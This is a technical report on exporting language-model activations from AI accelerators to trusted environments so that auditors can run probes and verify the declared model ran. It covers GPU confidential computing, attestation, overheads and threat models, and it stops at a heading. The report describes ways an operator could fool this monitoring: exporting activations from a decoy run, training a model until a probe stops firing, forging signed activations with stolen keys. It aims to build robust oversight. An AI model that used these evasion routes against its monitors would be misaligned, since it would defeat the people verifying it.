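# Hardware mechanisms for exporting model activations from AI accelerators to trusted environments

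## Activations, where they sit in an accelerator, and why a verifier wants them

Each layer of a neural network computes new vectors of numbers from earlier ones, and these intermediate vectors are called activations. In a large language model, they encode much about the text, such as its subject, the tone of a request and the words likely to follow. They are computed inside an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and most last a fraction of a second before later values overwrite them. The company that runs the chip can copy them out, but everyone else has to trust the company that the copy is genuine. Hardware mechanisms for exporting activations aim to remove the need for that trust by sending the activations, or some proof about them, to a place where the company cannot tamper with them.

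In this report, the operator runs the accelerators and is the party under examination. The verifier, which may be an auditor, a regulator or another state, wants evidence about what the model computed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.) calls them Prover and Verifier and points out that some treaties would put each state in both roles at once. A trusted environment is any place whose computation the verifier trusts, whether a sealed-off region of the operator's own machine, a dedicated chip, or a building that both sides have inspected.

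### The residual stream and three uses for it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its output back in. The residual stream is the usual target of capture because everything one layer passes to the next goes through it. For a text of S tokens and a model of width D, the residual stream at one layer is a table of S by D numbers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses such tables from Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

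A verifier's most immediate use for the table is to run a probe on it. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property of the model's state from its activations. In the linear case it computes

score = w·a + b

where a is the activation vector of one token at one layer, w is a vector of the same length learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. If the score, usually averaged over the tokens, passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of them did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes of this kind into the public product.

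Probes take little compute because the model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a linear probe that reads all layers, using the paper's figures of 46 layers and a width of 4,096 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model itself uses about 54 billion operations per token, by the usual rule of two per parameter. Copying the activations also adds little delay, at least in software. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no measurable delay from capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay with eight. Those figures exclude the time to run the probe, encrypt the activations or send them to a second machine.

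Hardware can establish that activations came from the model, but a probe that uses them can still be wrong. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts fail on long ones unless they are designed to handle them, and that even their best techniques only slightly reduced the success of attackers who adapt.

The needs of outside auditors who do interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, are less predictable. Such auditors choose their own inputs and often do not know beforehand which layer matters. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on all 80 layers of a model for each of six datasets, 480 probes in total, and kept the best one from each dataset. The search required activations from every layer, although the six selected probes use at most six layers. Most assessments today rely on public information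 and public products, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect that higher levels of assurance will require access to activations and weights, and sometimes the ability to modify the model.

Activations can also serve as evidence that the declared model ran. The residual stream at a late layer depends on the weights of every layer below it and on every earlier token, so a different model, or the same model on a different prompt, will almost surely produce different activations. A verifier who can independently compute the expected activations can compare them with the exported ones. This check doesn't require knowing what the activations encode about the text, and a small sample may be enough.

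### From the registers to the host

Where a verifier can capture an activation depends on how far the activation travels. It starts in one of the chip's many cores, in registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic units. Some shared on-chip memory sits next to the registers. On Nvidia's H100, the GPU that most of the relevant experiments use, on-chip storage totals roughly a hundred megabytes. The weights and most of the working data are in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the die and holds 80 GB on the common version.

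*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives approximate speeds for the H100's channels: 3 TB/s between the die and HBM, 900 GB/s over NVLink (Nvidia's direct link between accelerators), and 128 GB/s over PCIe (the standard bus that leads to the host CPU and the wider network). The PCIe figure combines both directions, so traffic leaving the chip gets about half of it.

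Many intermediate values are never written to HBM. A program that runs on an accelerator is called a kernel, and the simplest way to compute a layer is to run one kernel per operation, each reading its input from HBM and writing its result back. Because arithmetic is much faster than memory access, engineers fuse several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate values in registers and on-chip memory and writes only the final result to HBM. The best-known example is attention, the step that combines information across tokens. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the attention scores of a single head (one of dozens that work in parallel in each layer) form a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, or 134 MB at two bytes each. The widely used FlashAttention kernel computes this table in small tiles and discards each tile after use, so the full table never exists anywhere and a device cannot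 read it from HBM.

The residual stream is easier to capture, because the next kernel generally has to fetch it from HBM. But the software reuses the same buffer for each layer. The 7-billion-parameter model in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* took about 26 milliseconds for a full pass, which leaves less than a millisecond for each of its roughly thirty layers. To capture layer 15, an outside device has to read the buffer at the right moment or make the software keep a copy. The point of capture also matters. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* took each layer's output just before its addition to the residual stream, and a kernel that combines this addition with the preceding multiplication would never write that vector out separately. By contrast, the attention keys and values, which the model stores for every earlier token, stay in HBM for as long as the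 conversation does.

When a model is too large for one accelerator, activations travel over the links between accelerators during normal operation. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at two bytes each, more than one H100 can hold, so the operator splits the model across several chips. In one arrangement, each chip computes part of every layer, and the chips add up their partial results over NVLink. In another, each chip holds a block of consecutive layers and sends the residual stream to the next chip.

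PCIe is the last link, connecting the accelerator to the host CPU, which has its own memory and operating system. The operator controls both the link and the host, so it can read or replace activations there unless encryption protects them.

### How much data

An activation vector with a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number takes up 16 KB for one token at one layer. Across 80 layers, that comes to 1.3 MB per token. A server processing 10,000 tokens per second, including prompt tokens, would produce about 13 GB of activations per second.

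| What leaves the accelerator | Per token | At 10,000 tokens a second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB/s | 1.1 PB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 16 KB | 0.16 GB/s | 14 TB |
| One probe score of four bytes | 4 bytes | 40 KB/s | 3.5 GB |

Exporting activations at 13 gigabytes a second would use very little of the bandwidth of HBM or NVLink. It would take about a fifth of one PCIe link's outward capacity, which is tolerable, and over 100 gigabits a second on a network, which requires a high-end network card. Storing the data is harder, because one server would produce a petabyte a day. A single layer's activations fit easily through an ordinary ten-gigabit network port, as do those from all 80 layers for one token in a hundred, which come to nearly the same volume.

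The choice of layers and tokens therefore determines which channels are fast enough. A verifier who knows which layer to watch, or who can accept samples, can use a slow, simple channel, which is easier to inspect and harder to abuse. Capturing all activations continuously is feasible in theory but requires the fast paths, which are closest to hardware that only the manufacturer can change.

The last row of the table suggests an alternative, which is to run the probe next to the chip and export only its score. The all-layer probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* performs worse when it reads fewer layers, but it outputs only one number per token, so exporting the result takes almost no bandwidth. However, the verifier must then trust whatever computes the score, and cannot later apply a better probe to the same activations.

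### What an export has to achieve

Suppose a regulator requires a probe for bioweapons requests on a public chatbot. The operator has quietly retrained the model to be more compliant, and serves users from the retrained version on one rack of machines. On a second rack, it runs the declared model on the same prompts and exports the activations from there. These activations are unaltered and validly signed, but they come from a run that didn't produce the users' answers. The probe may flag only activations that indicate the model is going along with a request. In that case, it detects nothing when the declared model refuses, even though the retrained model answers the same request for users.

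The missing property was binding, which requires proof that the exported activations come from the declared model on the declared input. In a deployed service, the proof must also show that the same run produced the answer the user received.

A verifier also needs completeness, meaning that no relevant run is left out. An operator with perfect binding on 99% of its traffic can put the forbidden work in the remaining 1%, or on machines unknown to the verifier. Even a good mechanism on each chip does little about unknown machines. Brundage and colleagues treat omission as a problem for the highest levels of assurance. They propose, among other measures, random sampling of logs, protected channels for whistleblowers, and compute accounting, which means tracking where an operator's computing power goes so that a large undeclared run would leave some of it unaccounted for. They also say that compute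 accounting is hard to do well and that audits at the lower levels will probably have to trust operators' claims that nothing was omitted.

Integrity in transit is the easiest requirement to meet. Data may pass through the operator's CPU and network on its way from the chip to the trusted environment, and nothing on that path should be able to change it unnoticed. Authenticated encryption, a standard technique that hides data and exposes any alteration, is enough to ensure this. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all PCIe traffic of an H100 would take about 0.5% of its computing power. At that rate, encrypting the example's 13 GB/s would take about 0.05%.

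Third parties such as rivals and thieves should learn nothing from exported activations. Confidentiality towards the verifier is more delicate, because activations reveal much of the prompt they came from and may also reveal something about the model. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance is believed to make a state less secure, and they regard it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. One answer is to run the verifier's check on the full data but release only the result, reduced to a few bits. The verifier must also keep the probe's vector w secret, because an operator who learns it can train the model until the probe no longer fires. Brundage and colleagues accordingly ask for test environments in which the company under audit can neither watch nor influence the tests.

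The mechanism also costs money, adds delay and reduces throughput. How much overhead is tolerable depends on who insists on the mechanism. For their own design, Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an added 1 to 2% would be tolerable in typical circumstances, 5% if a regulation demands it, and 20% with backing at a high political level.

### Four building blocks

Designs differ in how they meet these requirements, but they draw on the same few techniques.

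An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated region designed so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change its memory. Intel, AMD and Arm all offer CPUs that support enclaves. Confidential computing is the practice of running whole workloads inside enclaves, which for AI usually means a protected virtual machine on the CPU connected to a protected GPU. An enclave protects any program the operator loads into it, so it would protect one that fabricates activations just as well as one that reports the real ones.

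Attestation is a statement, signed with a key held in the hardware, of which firmware and software a device has loaded. The device computes a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string that changes if any bit of the code changes. It signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot replay an old answer. The verifier compares the hash with that of a program it has examined and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Attestation by itself covers only the code. Petrie and Aarne describe schemes that also cover the data, in which the hardware key certifies a second key, which then signs everything loaded later. All of this depends on the hardware keys staying secret and the manufacturer acting in good faith. Rival states may find it hard to trust a manufacturer that answers to one of them. An attacker can also make some chips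 accept firmware they should reject by disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment in the firmware check.

A commitment is a cryptographic hash, handed over now, that binds the operator to data it may reveal later. This solves much of the volume problem, since a 32-byte hash can commit the operator to a petabyte of data. Petrie and Aarne describe a version for training runs, in which the hardware takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores only their hashes. In an audit, the developer must produce full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and input data that lead from one snapshot to the next. The operator must therefore commit to one set of data before learning which parts the verifier will check, though the hash does not show that the data were true when it was made.

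The verifier can check declared work by recomputation, in which it or a machine it trusts reruns part of the work and compares the results. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the software on an AI cluster issues certificates for its logs, and the verifier later tests the logged work through confidential computing or on a trusted cluster. For a language model, the second run is easier than the first because the text already exists and the model only has to process it. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a study of stopping failing AI agents early, obtained all its activations this way, by feeding logged transcripts back through the model. A verifier who has the weights, the text and enough trusted accelerators may therefore need exported activations only for comparison. The obstacles are that operators guard their weights closely, and that two chips adding the same numbers in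 a different order get slightly different sums, so the comparison has to allow some tolerance.

### Who might cheat

How much of this machinery a verifier needs depends on whom it suspects. Three cases are enough to sort the designs.

In the mildest case, the laboratory wants the export to succeed, perhaps to convince customers or an auditor. The dangers are bugs, misconfigured servers and outsiders. Theft of model weights deserves the most attention, since an attacker may need to break into only one device to get them. Capturing activations in ordinary software and encrypting them, or using an enclave for sensitive material, is probably adequate.

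Petrie and Aarne classify a domestic firm that might cheat as a covert adversary, one that will break the rules if it expects not to be caught. The firm keeps the machines in its own data centers or rents them from a cloud provider. Because its employees may talk, it can tell only a few of them about the scheme. Petrie and Aarne expect such a firm to look for firmware flaws that leave it a plausible excuse, or to tamper with a small number of devices that it can report as lost. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. They think software backed by enclaves may be good enough against such a firm, because a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide.

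They do not extend that judgement to a rival state with physical access to the machines. Such a state can put hundreds of specialists to work in secret, open up chips in a laboratory and take its time. It may even have helped design or make the verification hardware and left a weakness in it to use later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering at this level among the open problems. However, a treaty only needs cheating on a scale that matters to be expensive and likely to be detected, and seals, cameras, surprise inspections and intelligence work all contribute to that. An activation export also doesn't have to survive open defiance, because if a state disconnects it, the data stop and the other side knows.

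No shipped product appears to have been built to export activations to a verifier. The closest designs are either unbuilt proposals or products and prototypes made for other purposes, such as keeping a customer's data from a cloud provider or recording how a developer trained a model. The closest thing to a field trial that Brundage and colleagues mention is a set of tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The tests used PySyft, a framework from the non-profit OpenMined for evaluations that protect each side's secrets. They ran in enclaves on H100s, so far only with small systems outside production. The H100's protected mode is an off-the-shelf feature, so it is the natural place to start.

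## Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia built the H100's protected mode for customers who rent cloud GPUs and don't want the cloud provider to see their data or model. It introduced the mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, the next generation. The mode meets two needs of activation export. It lets the model run on software that a remote party can check, and it encrypts the path from the accelerator to a CPU enclave.

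Nvidia publishes only outlines of how its confidential computing mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together a fuller account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The team, most of them at IBM Research, ran an H100 in this mode, recorded what Nvidia's drivers sent to it, read the public parts of the driver source code and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They assume an attacker who controls the whole host machine, including its operating system, boot firmware and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), and who can watch and alter traffic on the PCIe bus. They exclude attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory inside. The mode is not guaranteed to keep working if the host shuts it down.

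For a verifier, that attacker is the operator. A cloud customer chooses the software inside the virtual machine and suspects only the host. A verifier also has to check that software, because the AI company exporting its activations usually writes it.

### Joining a virtual machine to a GPU

On the CPU, confidential computing uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Each encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so a hypervisor that reads this memory gets ciphertext. The host then assigns a GPU to the virtual machine.

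On the GPU, confidential computing begins with secure boot. Several small processors sit beside the compute cores, and each starts only after its firmware passes a signature check. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Nvidia's driver, running in the virtual machine, then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. This firmware is stored in ordinary memory that the host can alter, so the Foundation Security Processor verifies Nvidia's signature before letting it run. A unit called SEC2, which decrypts incoming data and checks signed commands, starts last.

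The driver and the GPU System Processor then perform a handshake using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices, and agree on a master secret. They use this secret to derive separate keys for each channel, for a total of 44 keys on an H100. The copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, use 32 of these keys. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, with separate inbound and outbound keys for user programs and for drivers.

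The GPU also closes off most of its HBM as a compute protected region. In normal operation, a host can read GPU memory and control registers through windows on the PCIe bus. Protected mode blocks the window onto the region and hides most of the registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the register window, the share of fields that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% in normal operation to 0.02% in protected mode. Compute cores that have used the protected region lose access to all memory outside it, so a kernel cannot write activations directly to unprotected memory. Data has to leave the region through an engine that encrypts it.

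Attestation completes the process. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into every GPU. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, and signs a report that contains hashes of the firmware and configuration. A program in the virtual machine follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It keeps its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver has been compromised. The program then checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, downloads the expected hashes from another Nvidia service and compares them with those in the report. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

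That lets the virtual machine verify that its GPU is genuine. A remote verifier needs evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU, and *OpenPcc* (2026) shows one way to provide it. This open-source prototype of a private chatbot service runs on a TDX virtual machine with a single H100. An Intel service checks the CPU and GPU reports together and signs one token that covers both. The virtual machine generates a key pair at startup and places the public key in a field of the CPU report reserved for user data. The signed token therefore commits to that key, and the check fails if a man in the middle substitutes another.

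*OpenPcc* uses the key to set up encryption for customers' prompts. The same construction could certify a key for signing exported activations, which would tie the activations to a particular attested machine, although nobody has tried this in the prototype. The overhead would be small because, although gathering and checking the evidence takes about two seconds, the resulting token can serve many requests during the five minutes it is valid.

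The GPU's report covers firmware and configuration but not the model, so identifying the model depends on the CPU side. The measured image has to include the serving program, and the program has to hash the weights it loads and report the result. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) considers gaps in the measurement perhaps the most likely failure. Environment variables and command-line options can change what a program does, and a poorly designed hash of the weights can produce the same value for two different models. In an export, an unmeasured option that selects the layer or turns off capture for some requests would be enough to defeat the scheme without breaking any cryptography.

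### From HBM to the CPU enclave

Suppose a model with a width of 8,192 processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and a verifier wants the residual stream after one of the middle layers. At two bytes per number, those activations take up 16.8 MB.

The kernel that finishes the layer writes the table to HBM, inside the protected region. Other kernels from the same virtual machine can read it there, and the GPU's firmware presumably can too. The host, network cards and other devices on the PCIe bus can't. *OpenPcc* states that the contents of HBM are encrypted, but Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory at runtime. The difference matters only if an attacker can probe memory inside the chip package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

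The serving software copies the table to a spare buffer because the next layer will soon overwrite the current one. The copy stays inside the protected region, where the same parties can read it.

To send the table out, a copy engine encrypts it and writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer in ordinary host memory, which both the GPU and the virtual machine can access. The operating system, the hypervisor and anyone with a probe on the bus can read the ciphertext. They learn how much data left the GPU and when, which may reveal the length of the prompt, but not its contents. If they change the ciphertext, the authentication tag no longer matches. Each channel also uses a counter in the encryption, so a replayed table fails the same check. An attacker can still delete the data or block the transfer.

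The driver in the virtual machine then copies the ciphertext into private memory and decrypts it on the CPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB off a B200, a Blackwell chip, and recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption function, each handling about 517 KB. At that size, the example's table would arrive in about thirty pieces.

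The activations are in plaintext in the CPU enclave at this point. The host can't read them, but any administrator of the virtual machine can read or replace them. If the operator is under suspicion, this is where the activations are most exposed along the route. To reduce this risk, *OpenPcc* removes remote login, the command shell and all privileged accounts from the virtual machine's image. A program in the enclave can then encrypt the activations for the verifier, or run a probe on them and send only the score.

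Parts of this route are inferred. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and the kind that would carry activations was the one they could observe least.

| Traffic | What the tests on the H100 found |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted. Queue positions and headers readable, and an attacker can change them to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
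| Memory transfers through the GPU System Processor | Encrypted. Duration gives a rough indication of size |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted. The host can see when a new fault arrives |
| Automatic movement of memory between CPU and GPU | Main commands encrypted. Some queue pointers and completion signals of the setup channel unprotected |
| Orders to wipe freed memory | Signed but readable. Completion signals unprotected |
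| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running user programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Nearly all the weaknesses concern metadata and signalling. Gu and colleagues found no bulk data in plaintext, and they reported their findings to Nvidia. An export would use CUDA's ordinary copy function, but for that function they observed only that the software fetches the appropriate keys. They describe the rest of their account as reasoned speculation about what a secure design would have to do. The decryption calls on the B200 support that account for large copies off the GPU, but Asad and Grunseid were measuring speed and did not test whether an attacker could interfere with the commands that start those copies.

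### Several GPUs, and the step to Blackwell

Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because the software on their machine did not support more. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a Hopper mode that assigns several H100s to one virtual machine. It encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. In a model split across GPUs, activations cross NVLink many times per token, so an attacker who can intercept those links or the switches between them could read or alter activations before export.

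Blackwell closes this gap by encrypting NVLink as well. A verifier who tapped the links would therefore see only ciphertext.

Blackwell was also expected to bring trusted I/O, which would let the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted bus, without staging buffers. But Gu and colleagues note that a later driver still used the buffers on both generations, and that the Linux kernel gained its first support for trusted I/O only in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that the B200 still used staging buffers. An exported activation therefore takes the same route to the CPU on both generations.

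Asad and Grunseid served models with 229 and 397 billion parameters on eight protected B200 GPUs with encrypted links, and trained two smaller models of just over 40 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, states that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support multi-GPU workloads, and calls scale the central limitation. The B200 results contradict this claim, which comes from an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues and was already too broad for Hopper, given Protected PCIe.

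The B200 tests all ran on a single server, so they provide little evidence about frontier training, which uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators and was Ansari's main concern. In protected mode, network cards cannot directly access GPU memory, so traffic between servers must pass through the CPU and the staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid describe this as a harder problem and did not measure it. The single-server limit matters less for exporting activations from a deployed model, since eight B200s have over 1.4 TB of usable memory combined, enough for many large models.

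### What protected mode costs

Asad and Grunseid ran every test on the same server, disks and GPUs, once in protected mode and once without it. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of confidential computing, which is a reason for some caution about their favourable figures. But they also publish the unfavourable ones and trace the slowdown to two separate causes.

The first cause is a fixed cost for every operation that the host starts. A CPU drives a GPU by submitting kernels to it, and in protected mode each submission goes through an encrypted command channel. The time per submission rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. When a model generates text, this gives

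added time per step ≈ host submissions per step × 12 microseconds

where one step produces one token for each request in progress. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, protected mode lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The remedy is a CUDA graph, a recording of the whole sequence that the CPU can start with a single command. With a graph, the step took 2.59 milliseconds instead of 2.50.

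Serving software often uses graphs only in part. The popular program vLLM divided each step into about 185 submissions, and its output on a 9-billion-parameter model fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The paper presents this as precise confirmation of the formula, but it derives the figure of 185 from the measured delay and reports no separate count.

SGLang, another serving program, lost 34 to 39% on an 8-billion-parameter model. After each step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens to the CPU, and SGLang normally lets this copy run in the background while the next step begins. In protected mode, the program has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread restored the overlap. With that patch and full graphs, the loss on a 72-billion-parameter model was under 1% at every load tested, and a median of 1.2% across ten combinations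 of prompt and answer length. A fixed delay matters less on a larger model, whose steps take longer, but the patches also brought the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds back to 5.63, the same as without protection.

The second cause is the encryption of traffic between GPUs, which adds a roughly constant overhead per byte. Direct copies over NVLink lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth. For the operation that adds up partial results across GPUs, the paper reports a loss of 10%, but its measured speeds of 185 and 156 GB/s imply nearly 16%. The effect on users depends on how much of its time the model spends exchanging data. On eight GPUs, the 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% of its throughput with answers of 2,048 tokens and 14% with answers of 256 tokens, because most of the encryption overhead arises while the model reads the prompt. On four GPUs, the loss with long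 answers was 1.5%.

| Study | Hardware | Model and software | Effect of protected mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 8 billion parameters, stock SGLang | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 72 billion, patched SGLang | Under 1% less across loads, up to 6.5% less with some text lengths |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 229 billion, patched SGLang | About 3% less with long answers, 14% less with short ones |
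| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training, just over 40 billion | Steps 11–13% longer, 24% longer with 8-bit numbers |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7 and 30 billion | 15.0% and 17.5% less throughput |
| *OpenPcc* | 1 H100 | 8 billion, vLLM | Median 3.8% slower generation |

The low figures of 1 to 3% therefore describe patched software, full graphs and long answers.

The H100 results fall between the extremes. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a machine from Google's cloud and sent it requests at a fixed rate. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, protected run, which equal the table's losses of 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the unprotected run. In protected mode, the first token arrived 22 to 28% later. Under increasing load, the larger model reached its maximum at 32 simultaneous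 requests in protected mode, instead of about 40. They did not profile the system, so their data cannot show how much of the loss better software would recover.

*OpenPcc* tested 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size and found a median increase of 6.7% in the time to the first token, as well as the small loss in generation speed. Its baseline already includes delays from a gateway and a network service, which makes any delay from protected mode look small. At the largest setting, the gateway and service cut the unprotected speed from 63 to 26 tokens per second for each request.

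The three teams used different software and workloads, so their figures don't show whether confidential computing has lower overhead on Blackwell itself than on Hopper. No independent group appears to have reproduced the 1 to 3% result. Asad and Grunseid support it by citing Nvidia, which also has an interest in the result.

### What an export would add

An activation export would mainly increase the overhead per host operation. It would work like the token readback that slowed SGLang, but with far more data. For each copy, the CPU must issue a command, the data must be encrypted, and the GPU must pause unless the software has been patched. None of the studies measured an export, but the B200's transfer speeds allow an estimate.

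Copying 16 KB of activations separately from each of 80 layers would add about 2.6 milliseconds per token for a single request. Each encrypted copy of that size takes roughly 33 microseconds, nearly all of it overhead. If the GPU instead collects the activations in a spare buffer and sends all 1.3 MB at the end of the step, the transfer takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The copies into the spare buffer can be part of the CUDA graph and need no extra commands. Research tools that hook into every layer generally run without CUDA graphs, so they would incur the full overhead on each submission.

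At high volume, bandwidth becomes the limit. Exporting all 80 layers at 10,000 tokens per second requires 13 GB/s, but encrypted transfers reach only about 10 GB/s per GPU. The driver performs the encryption and decryption for each GPU on a single CPU core, and additional threads don't help. One GPU can't sustain the export, but eight can share it at 1.6 GB/s each. Elsewhere in the paper, Asad and Grunseid give a speed of 3.5 GB/s for encrypted transfers and don't explain the difference. At that speed, the shared export would use almost half of each GPU's encrypted bandwidth.

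Exporting activations need not add much traffic between GPUs. GPUs that share the work of each layer commonly all hold the full residual stream after that layer, so each can export a different portion. GPUs that hold separate blocks of layers can each export the activations from their own block. A verifier who wants only one layer's activations needs 0.16 GB/s, less than 2% of a single channel at the higher speed. A probe that runs on the GPU could send its four-byte score along with the token readback, without the activations ever leaving the protected region.

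### What the enclave asks its users to trust

Speed is thus a manageable problem for most kinds of export. It is harder to settle whether a verifier can believe the attestation. Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part to accept. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. They could then invent activations on an ordinary computer and present them as the output of an attested H100. Nvidia and Intel are separate from the company that runs a chatbot, which is reassuring for its customers, and *OpenPcc* counts this among its strengths. But both vendors are American, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably can't rely only on vendors from one country.

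The GPU's firmware is also closed-source. A verifier can read the virtual machine's source code, build the image and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. For the GPU, it can only compare the attested hash with a value that Nvidia publishes. A match shows that the chip is running Nvidia's firmware, but not what that firmware does. Gu and colleagues had full control of the drivers but could not determine which of two security processors produces the attestation report, or the purpose of the 1,042 register fields that remain visible in protected mode. They reason that the choice of processor doesn't affect security because both are inside the trusted boundary, which is a fair answer for users who already trust Nvidia with everything inside that boundary.

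Researchers have repeatedly broken CPU enclaves, sometimes by controlling the host's software and sometimes through physical access to the machine. These attacks exposed protected data and, in some cases, secret keys. Manufacturers fix many of the flaws through updates, which help only if verifiers reject machines that lack them. Gloria Z argues that a deployment on old firmware should count as insecure as soon as a patch appears. The client in *OpenPcc* accepts machines reported as out of date. A commercial service may prefer that to turning customers away, but a verifier who did the same would be relying on protections with known flaws.

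An attestation also covers only the machine that supplies it. Gloria Z points out that the host could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, and the first could not detect this. In her example of 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, 1% of the capacity can perform about 10^24 operations in 100 days, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the institute.

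### Seals, inspections and independent checks

Ansari argues that hardware for governance should reveal tampering but doesn't have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards meet this standard by combining records of nuclear material with seals, cameras and inspections. Gloria Z lists other checks that could support enclaves, including measuring power and network use, recomputing randomly chosen work, and issuing unannounced challenges that a machine can answer in time only if the declared model is in its memory.

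Seals and cameras help against physical attacks, because an attacker has to reach a server to attach equipment to it. Power and network measurements can show that a supposedly idle machine is busy, although Gloria Z knows of no settled design that would bound the hidden computing power tightly enough. Neither helps if someone has copied the signing keys, since the forger needs no access to the site. Recomputation does help in that case, because a trusted machine can run the declared model on the declared text and detect a forgery if the activations differ, even if the signature is valid. The operator would therefore have to defeat both the enclave and the recomputation to pass off forged activations.

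Today's enclaves are probably sufficient for a laboratory that wants the export to succeed, since they protect the activations from outsiders and from most of the laboratory's own staff. Petrie and Aarne think enclaves may be good enough. For a domestic firm that might cheat, this view is more plausible if the verifier requires current firmware, reviews the image's source code and visits occasionally, because the firm would then have to involve more people and leave more traces to cheat.

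Nvidia's threat model excludes the laboratory attacks on chips that a rival state could mount, and Ansari's ratings reflect that gap. Ansari rates attestation that builds on existing commercial enclaves as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. Ansari rates attestation of AI accelerator workloads at the standard governance requires as still needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Support for eight GPUs removes one reason for the lower rating but does not address resistance to attacks by a state.

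Open designs might eventually change the rating. Gloria Z notes that some commercial products use OpenTitan and Caliptra, two public designs for the security component that holds a chip's keys and checks its firmware. Outsiders can examine these designs, but they must still verify that the factory followed them and kept no copy of the keys. Until they can do that, a state that receives attested activations from a rival would have to treat them as declarations and recompute a sample before relying on them.

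## Capturing activations inside an enclave: the Pour Demain test

Protected mode is useful for activation export only if capture software can run inside it. In 2026, Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, tested this on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. It ran the model in an enclave with eight H200s, which are later Hopper GPUs with more memory than the H100, and captured activations with vLLM-Lens, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute. Tinfoil, which rents out enclaves, hosted the test. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, describes the test. Tinfoil has a product to sell, but the paper includes enough timings for readers to check its headline figure.

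### What each side brings

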